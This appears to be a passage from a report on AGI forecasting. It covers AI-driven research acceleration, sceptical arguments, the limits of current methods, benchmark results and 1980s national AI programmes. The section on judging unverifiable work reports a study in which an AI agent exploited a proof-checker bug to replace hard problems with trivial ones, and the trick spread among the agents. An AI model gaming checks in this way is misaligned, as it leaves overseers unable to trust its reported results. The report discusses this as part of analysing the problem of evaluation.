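The main estimate gives a product of 0.47, close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply. On this reading, the assessment supports the September calculation that AI roughly doubles the pace of research at Anthropic and that the loop is about half as strong as it would need to be to overcome diminishing returns.

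The formula, however, assumes that the pace has settled, which never happens in a loop with a product above one. A laboratory heading for runaway acceleration would also pass through a speed-up of 1.9. Anthropic's acceleration is only about a year old, and METR saw nothing that would stop it from continuing. The assessment therefore makes a self-sustaining acceleration more plausible than it looked in September, without showing that one has begun. A speed-up still near twofold in late 2027 would be good evidence that the loop raises the pace but does not run away.

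### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

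In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight because it rests on an index that the company tracked over time, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure. AI's contribution may also have grown between the report and the interview, but a few weeks is a short time for such a large change.

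The two statements could also both be true if ideas are getting harder to find. A laboratory would then need ever more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. Google DeepMind's progress might have slowed without it. In that case, a steady trend would be evidence both that AI is doing a lot of research and that diminishing returns are offsetting its contribution. This would still be valuable to a national effort, since hiring alone could not have kept the pace steady for long.

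Two companies are a small sample, and each measured itself with its own index. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers lies between the two results, so Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research, or better placed to benefit from it.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Writing code faster helps little if the laboratory is waiting for experiments to finish. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, so millions of AI researchers would be nearly useless. But a better researcher can learn more from each experiment, so AI with good judgement would make better use of scarce computing power.

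*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures AI models' research judgement separately from their coding skill, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The study recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

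If the result carried over to a laboratory's real work, replacing human judgement with the model's would help as much as 2.3 times the computing power for experiments. That would ease the bottleneck but not remove it. The result also weakens the argument that research taste will remain uniquely human for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

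Eight tasks cannot represent all of AI research, and the recruited experts were not necessarily as good as the people who run the largest projects. The tasks also came with the question already chosen. Models did badly when METR asked them to design new evaluations, where much of the difficulty is deciding what is worth asking. So AI may already be good at choosing experiments within a project but still be poor at deciding which projects to pursue.

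### Ramez Naam's sceptical case

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam says that narrow superintelligence already exists, but that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest and returns are diminishing sharply despite the impressive numbers. On this account, developers keep up the pace only by using exponentially more resources, and they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

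Naam disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues less than it seems. In their formula, a loop five to ten times too weak has a product between 0.1 and 0.2. The product would be that low if the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 had made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. That range is reasonable, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and it overlaps with the lower end of what technical workers told METR.

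Naam also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published five weeks later, is the most direct reply. A feedback loop as weak as the one Naam describes would speed up progress by only 1.1- to 1.25-fold. METR's lowest analysis is consistent with a speedup that small, but its main estimate and its estimate for all developers are not. Naam's essay also relied on what outsiders could see in September. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and that the acceleration shows only when these are counted.

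Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, writes in the introduction that he is agnostic about an explosion. He doubts that the question matters much in practice, because AI is improving so fast that it will probably be strongly superhuman in most respects soon anyway. He may be right, but his argument assumes that the other sources of growth continue. If computing power stops growing fivefold a year, the strength of the loop will largely determine how fast AI improves. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

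On present evidence, Naam is probably right that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but "five to ten times" looks too pessimistic. A factor of about two to four fits METR's estimates better.

### Why a loop could start and then fade

A loop that crosses the threshold can fall below it again, because any of the three terms can change. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, total computing needs fall to 55% of their original level, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if AI makes it infinitely efficient, the gain is only twofold, and further progress depends on the process AI cannot improve.

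Some processes also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs. They also cite work comparing AI research to picking apples. A model quickly picks all the apples within reach, and then only a better model, which can reach higher, can pick many more.

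*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines two ways better AI adds to research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. In the simpler Jones model, enough first-year students could replace a brilliant researcher such as Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead assumes that research consists of many tasks, and that high output on one cannot fully make up for a shortage on another.

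This limits what partial automation can do. With unlimited computing power for the automated tasks, research output could rise to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times its original level, where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is about six times the original output. At 90% it is more than 360 times. The last few tasks that need humans therefore matter enormously. But automating every task is not enough either, since a fixed stock of chips would then have to cover more tasks without supplying any more labour.

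An explosion in this model needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Each has its own rate of return, and both have to be above one:

| Type of progress | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli ran many simulations, drawing each input from its range of plausible values, and 49% of them produced an explosion. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress did, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which would lower the 49% figure, so it should not be read as a forecast. The more useful result is that AI may become good enough to do the research before it becomes cheap enough to do enough of it.

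Computing power limits how much AI can speed up AI research, because AI researchers, their experiments and paying customers all need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding models' share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it cannot keep growing at that rate. Some of the recent acceleration may come from this one-time shift. And if the best algorithms help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the years up to 2023, better ideas will eventually need larger training runs to be useful.

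Experiments also take time, no matter how capable the researcher is. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more. Suppose each new generation needs three months of research and then three months of training. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the cycle would shrink from six months to 3.3, so generations would arrive less than twice as often. Laboratories can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

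Even after AI has taken over all the research, the acceleration could stop because new ideas become harder to find. At that point, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so the acceleration continues only if the return to research is above one. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But those estimates leave out the contribution of computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* includes it and finds a return below one, in which case progress would slow down.

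Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

Money could make up for part of a weak research loop. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. In Cunningham and colleagues' extended version of the condition, these economic loops add to the research loop, so a research loop of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from them to reach 1. This acceleration would be much slower than one in software alone, because each round would have to wait for new factories, power connections and data centres. It would also depend on customers continuing to pay more for each generation of models.

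## Whether today's methods can produce general ability

The calculations so far treat capability as a single quantity that rises with computing power, data and research. Some researchers think AGI needs certain abilities, such as learning on the job, that the present method of pretraining on human data followed by reinforcement learning will not produce at any scale. All the leading laboratories rely on that method, so they could all keep improving their systems without ever reaching AGI. This could happen even without diminishing returns, because steady gains from each dollar spent would not supply the missing abilities.

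Genewein and colleagues agree that pretraining ever larger models will not be enough, and report a fairly broad consensus that the present method as a whole also falls short. Many researchers with access to the largest models are working on longer-lasting memory, which would extend the method, but nobody can forecast when a completely new kind of network will arrive to replace it.

Genewein and colleagues think the current method may evolve fairly smoothly into one that is sufficient, in which case the gaps would slow progress without stopping it. The method has already changed a great deal. Over the past year, the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. But Genewein and colleagues can't rule out that some problems will require a different method, especially any that make large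 ready-made datasets unsuitable for training.

Many researchers doubted current methods before the results of 2026. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, though they could still expect another route to work. There were 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that more than 60% expected human-like reasoning to need a large symbolic component, meaning explicit rules and logic. The survey came out in March 2025, before GPT-5, so it records opinions about much weaker systems than today's.

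### An argument that no learning method can work

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim: building human-level AI by machine learning is infeasible in principle. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and has unlimited, error-free examples of what people do in different situations. The engineer has to find a program A, of limited size, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would allow:

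P(A's behaviour in situation s is human-like) ≥ chance + ε

Van Rooij and colleagues consider the problem of finding a program that, in a situation drawn at random, is more likely to succeed, by a small margin, than one that picks its behaviour at random. They prove that no efficient method can always find such a program, unless computers can efficiently solve a class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. The time needed would grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no budget could keep up. They conclude that any system built soon will at best be a decoy that looks like human-level AI.

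The proof's weak point is the word "always". It shows that some patterns of behaviour, such as those that work like a secret code, would defeat every efficient method, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of them. Guerzhoy (2024) raises this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, and adds that a sound proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and allow for the built-in tendencies of particular learning methods. Language models already predict people's next words far better than chance, so at least a large part of human behaviour is learnable in practice.

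The argument also assumes that AGI has to behave like a person, when it only has to do the work as well as one. Genewein and colleagues note that provably perfect chess, for example, would need a search too large for any computer, yet programs play extremely well by using approximations. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect national efforts to fail, and the specific gaps in today's systems give a better one.

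### Learning after deployment

A deployed model usually has frozen parameters, so it can't learn lasting lessons from its mistakes as a new employee can. It can use new information only if that information is in its context (the text it can take into account at one time) or in notes it has saved. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage under the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues.

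Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers it a basic flaw that language models learn to imitate what people would say. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that real intelligence learns from the consequences of its own actions, and he doubted that a system without goals in the world was a good place to start. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Supporters of large language models often cite the essay, but Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those models.

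The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but training on new material tends to overwrite what a network learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that slows changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks. A company whose model learned separately from each customer would also end up with thousands of different models, and would need to test each one for safety.

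Developers have therefore concentrated on better memory outside the parameters, which helps a lot. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 games depended on preserving its hidden reasoning between requests. With that memory, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, while its best score without it was 62.7%. But a game is short compared with the months or years an employee spends gaining experience.

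AI can also learn as a population. Genewein and colleagues point out that the proofs, tools and notes one model produces can help other copies and become training data for the next generation. If a laboratory releases a new model every few months, its AI keeps learning even though no single model does. This should work well for knowledge that many users need, but less well for private knowledge, such as how one hospital runs its wards. Developers can therefore probably narrow the gap in long-term memory considerably before they close it.

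### Learning from few examples

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, allows 100 million words. Llama's training text was about 100,000 times as large, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because children also see and touch things and evolution has shaped their brains.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks this points to a deeper weakness. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He likened today's models to a student who becomes the best at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, and said that a student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. Sutskever expected further scaling to keep bringing improvements while something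 important stayed missing, which is very close to the claim that every effort could end in incremental advances. But he also thought that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has long argued that developers confuse memorised skills with general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. The abstract of a talk by Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, begins, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Results on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to confirm this at first. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

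Within months, the best models had nearly solved it. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In November, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the median human player, although the foundation had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

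Part of the rise came from changes in how the models were run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% officially, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI raised its score above Opus 5's by using a newer interface and two extra settings. Chollet considers such settings fair if the developer did not design them for the test and every customer can use them. The November scores probably come from similar set-ups, because the score listed for GPT-6 is the one it reached with preserved reasoning. But the settings don't explain the whole rise, since the best OpenAI score in the standard set-up also went from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

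After the Astra release, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). An October article by Afifi-Sabet (2026), *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quoted his 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. That remark predates this change in his views, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks now.

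Chollet may still have been right about pretraining, since by 2026 developers were relying much more on reinforcement learning and better memory. If so, ARC-AGI-3 is an example of the smooth evolution that Genewein and colleagues describe. ARC-AGI-3 is not conclusive, because computers can easily generate and score games, so laboratories could train their models on thousands of similar ones.

On the same list, only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all in the United States, have models that score close to 100%. xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 10.1%, and the best score from the Chinese company DeepSeek is 5.8%, for a model in its smaller Flash line.

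### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta around the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including what would happen if the system took a particular action. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that large language models were basically a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

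LeCun's alternative learns mainly from video and predicts an abstract description of what comes next. If a glass falls off a table, nobody can predict where each splinter will land, but a useful model should predict that the glass will break. His former team at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) in this way on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. Doing this with so little robot data is impressive, but picking up and placing objects is a simple task.

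Training on records of other people's actions causes another problem, which Genewein and colleagues mention among the possible reasons to replace the present method. Suppose a model learns from records of doctors who prescribed antibiotics after seeing a test result that the records leave out. In those records, a prescription is good evidence of an infection. If the model later writes a prescription, it may treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient is infected. More records of the same kind won't fix this, but letting the model act and see the consequences can.

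Some of AI's failures in paid work also suggest that it represents physical objects poorly. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which tested models from 2025 on real freelance projects, reports inconsistencies in 14.8% of failed projects, such as a house whose design changed from one 3D view to another. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that a newer model, GPT-5.5, delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model it built was malformed. To count as AGI, an AI must be able to do the cognitive work of architects and engineers, even if it has no robot body.

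The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs world models made of explicit symbols. GPT-6 Astra now builds something of this kind. While playing ARC-AGI-3, it invented a compact notation for the objects, their positions and the rules. When ARC Prize let it run code in a maze game, it wrote its own solver and checked its predictions against what happened. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He notes that several reports suggest the model is a real advance, but stresses that his view is very tentative and that the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems in open-ended real-world tasks.

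Marcus still rejects the claim that AGI has arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports his reply to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also has a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten difficult tasks, and as far as he knew, AI had completed none of them by September. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and that critics keep raising the standard for AGI. That is a reasonable complaint about the bet, but it does not address Marcus's doubts about everyday tasks.

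### Forming new concepts

Today's models learn mainly from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force, gene and inflation. AI trained on these concepts may be very good at recombining them but unable to form new ones from raw data, a concern Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They think a modern model trained on just as much text, but with no science from Newton onward, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation.

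The barrier rests partly on a philosophical premise from Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's contributors. He argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, and that this takes an agent with experiences that can connect symbols to physical reality. Many philosophers and computer scientists would reject that premise. The thought experiment is also weaker evidence for the barrier than it seems, because a person who had only those books would almost certainly fail too. Getting from Newton to Einstein took generations of scientists with instruments and experiments.

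AI has recently produced striking results in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is intractable. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

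These proofs show that AI can do far more than repeat known results. It is harder to say whether they contain new concepts. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. But the origin of the Navier–Stokes idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

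The Unique Games proof is strong evidence against a general inability to invent, but the hypothesis is about finding concepts in raw observations, and a mathematical proof starts from definitions that people have already written down. Science also needs experiments. Genewein and colleagues note that AI could propose new physical laws very quickly but would still have to wait for chemical reactions to run or organisms to grow. Developers could ease this by connecting AI to laboratories and training it on sensor data.

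The barrier matters more for superintelligence than for AGI. Most skilled people never introduce a basic scientific concept, so a system could match them at virtually all cognitive tasks without doing so. Genewein and colleagues say that the barrier might hold individual systems at about the level of AGI, while large groups of them could still go further. If they are right, a national effort could build AGI without building a machine that rivals Einstein.

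### Judging work that has no clear check

A proof checker can verify each of a model's attempts at a proof, but no program can reliably assess whether an advertisement is persuasive or a bathroom well designed. Genewein and colleagues call the general form of this difficulty the evaluation problem. To keep improving, AI needs frequent feedback that is quick to produce, covers general ability and still works once the AI is better than its human judges. Nobody yet knows how to supply such feedback. Without it, progress could stall, or a model could learn to exploit flaws in the test.

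Even a formal check can fail under this pressure. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Genewein and colleagues take this as a hint that AI could help to supervise other AI, provided the supervisors resist persuasion.

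The Remote Labor Index shows how unreliable an AI judge can be on ordinary work. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened each project in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept it. The developers tuned it until its overall acceptance rate for older models matched that of human judges, then applied it to two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if it accepted every project that people did, about 65% of its approvals were wrong. It accepted 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.33%, so at least 56% of those approvals were wrong.

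A laboratory that used this judge for reinforcement learning would often reward work that clients would reject. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough to track relative progress. The Center for AI Safety also got better results by having a second AI criticise each piece of work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. But checking a 3D model takes many of the same skills as making one, so AI judges are likely to be weakest where the AI models they judge most need correction. Human experts could judge the work better, but they would be slower and cost much more.

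### Results on paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index is the best available test of whether the gains of 2026 extend to this kind of work. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

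When the test came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Opus 4.8. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives 16.1% for the same update. The test has so few projects that the margin of error is probably about five percentage points either way, but the improvement since October 2025 is far too large to be chance.

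The odds of success rose about 7.3-fold in nine months. If they kept rising at that pace, the best system would succeed on about 58% of projects in April 2027 and 91% in January 2028. However, two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the systems also changed in ways other than the model, some of which cannot be repeated. The original systems could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had better software tools and an AI critic.

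Even a perfect score on the index would not amount to AGI, because Scale Labs excluded projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and projects whose success takes a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar tests for Epoch AI. They expect higher scores to go with real usefulness, but find the tasks too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

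### Whether success carries over

If practice on proofs and code also made models better at everything else, developers could avoid much of the evaluation problem. Some carry-over is likely, because planning a long task and noticing one's own mistakes are useful almost everywhere. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested this by training versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other areas, but training on worked solutions often made the model lose general abilities. Most of the other tasks also had answers that were easy to check, so the study is better evidence of transfer between subjects than of transfer to open-ended work.

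Public results from 2026 are consistent with partial transfer. Astra did much better than its predecessor at office routines as well as at games and mathematics, and the best score on freelance projects rose sixfold in nine months. But performance remains very uneven, and Fable 5 still failed more than four fifths of the freelance projects. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement in office work came from training on mathematics and coding, because laboratories also train on office tasks.

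Time horizons measured on software tasks are a poor guide to ability on other kinds of work. METR's measure is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music that a professional would write down quickly. A model with a time horizon of one working month on software tasks could therefore be unable to do many jobs that take a person an afternoon. Reaching the one-month mark used in forecasts based on Whitfill and colleagues' model would not by itself show that a country had built AGI.

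Researchers disagree about how long the gap between tidy and messy tasks will last. Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists the nature of this gap as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see it growing. The gap closely resembles the split between narrow and broad capabilities in Cunningham and colleagues' model, where research speeds up while most other abilities lag.

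Results from 2026 make it risky to assume that any particular gap will last. Difficulty learning the rules of an unfamiliar game looked like a basic weakness in the spring but had largely disappeared by the autumn. However, developers had a clear score to improve on those games, and they lack one for much of the work people are paid to do. The Remote Labor Index does not yet list any of the autumn models that mastered ARC-AGI-3. If those models also complete most of its projects, the case that today's methods are missing an ingredient will be much weaker. A score still near 16% would suggest that skill at unfamiliar games carries over very little to paid work.

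## What earlier national technology programmes achieved

Japan, the United States and Britain all started national AI programmes in the early 1980s. Each produced some useful research but fell short of its sponsors' hopes. The programmes to build the atomic bomb, land people on the Moon and sequence the human genome looked at least as ambitious, and each succeeded within 13 years. Comparing the two groups helps to show when heavy spending on a distant technical goal is likely to work.

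### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, after holding well over a hundred planning meetings, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer that could reason with knowledge. MITI spent about ¥54 billion on it over 11 years, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to $417 million and puts the staff at around 100 young engineers. They worked at a central institute, ICOT, mostly on loan from computer manufacturers.

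ICOT based its work on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer deduces what follows. For example, if the programmer enters that Ann is Ben's parent, that Ben is Carl's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can infer that Ann is Carl's grandparent. MITI wanted a machine with about 1,000 processors that made between 100 million and a billion such inferences a second. The engineers began with Prolog, an existing logic language, but it was poorly suited to many processors working at once, so they designed another language, KL1, and wrote an operating system in it.

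Japan's Fifth Generation project reached the lower end of its speed target. Its largest machine had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) gives a speed of about 150 million inferences a second. But the public had expected much more. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described a campaign to build a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. It also called the project a multibillion-dollar effort, which was several times its real cost.

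The applications never got beyond demonstrations. Feigenbaum and Shrobe write that the manufacturers became disenchanted because customers found little use for the machines and ICOT relied on a language outside the mainstream. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, who had followed the project from the start, thought ICOT had shown its approach to be practical but not clearly superior. Shapiro (1992) blamed the short time left for applications and the artificial setting in which they were developed, without the people who would need them. MITI had also fixed the stages and hardware deliverables in advance. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, considered this unsuitable for ten years of basic research.

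The special hardware was also a problem because, as Bibel (1992) acknowledged in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, ordinary computers may improve enough to cancel out a specialised machine's advantage before engineers finish building it. Outsiders also had little use for ICOT's software while it ran only on ICOT's own machines. A two-year follow-on project began moving it to standard computers in 1993.

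Bibel, a sympathetic reviewer, nonetheless called the project an outstanding scientific success, but conceded that its economic impact was probably close to zero. ICOT had written an unusual amount of software for parallel computers, and the speed of some programs rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. The project also advanced constraint programming, in which the programmer states the conditions an answer must meet and the computer searches for one. Its most lasting result may have been the engineers it trained in advanced computer science. Watkins, drawing on a 1992 *New York Times* article, says there were hundreds, perhaps thousands, of them.

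Inference speed was easy to measure but turned out to be a poor indicator of whether a machine could hold a conversation. A government that sets its laboratories a target benchmark score today likewise risks getting the score without the ability it wants.

### The American Strategic Computing Initiative

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993. Many companies and university groups took part. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, describes the goal as machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a human.

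Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, pictured it as a pyramid. Better chips would make better computers possible, those computers would run better AI software, and machine intelligence would sit at the top. Kahn thought research was too unpredictable to promise particular products, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not fund the programme without such promises. DARPA therefore promised, in its published plan, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

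The AI layer of the pyramid held back the rest. DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert system, which would apply rules gathered from human specialists and take on a new subject when given new rules. Researchers could build expert systems for single tasks, but they never combined the kinds of reasoning a general one needed. Computer vision also fell short because no algorithm could reliably turn camera data into a coherent picture of a scene. DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

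Poor management added to Strategic Computing's problems. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a plan on the programme, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 disrupted it further. But they doubt that better management would have saved it. The Apollo spacecraft had more than seven million parts, yet its engineers either had the components or knew roughly how to make them. Strategic Computing depended on components that nobody had invented, so nobody could plan how they would fit together.

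Some parts of the programme did very well. By late 1989 a speech system called Sphinx recognised a 1,000-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to normal speed. The Navy got two useful planning systems. Another planning tool, DART, helped plan the move of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990, and by some accounts that alone justified everything DARPA had spent on AI in the programme. DARPA also helped prove that computers with hundreds or thousands of processors could work, although they were hard to program. AI training now depends on using many processors at once, though its chips descend from graphics cards.

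By the late 1980s it was clear that the programme would not produce machine intelligence. DARPA quietly redirected the work towards fast scientific computing, and Congress never asked for a full account. Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* points out that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web at the same time with almost no funding.

### Britain's Alvey programme

The British government set up the Alvey programme in 1983, largely in response to Japan's announcement. It was a five-year, £350 million programme, according to Keliher's *Policy-making in information technology* (1987). The government paid more than half and companies the rest. The programme covered knowledge-based systems, software engineering, chip design and how people interact with computers.

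A minister's answer in Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, describes Alvey as "pre-competitive" research, which rival companies can share because it stops short of a product. Alvey did not aim to build a single machine. The hope was that British companies would turn the results into products and compete better with Japanese and American companies.

When the money ran out, most of the cost of that last step was still to come. Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reports that a committee from government, industry and universities asked for another $1.5 billion, nearly half of it for applications. The committee did not get a programme on that scale. In April 1988 a minister confirmed in Hansard that there was no follow-up to Alvey, and pointed to a scheme of about £84 million and to European research. Two years later the Japanese company Fujitsu,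 which had built the 512-processor Fifth Generation machine, bought 80% of Britain's main computer maker, ICL.

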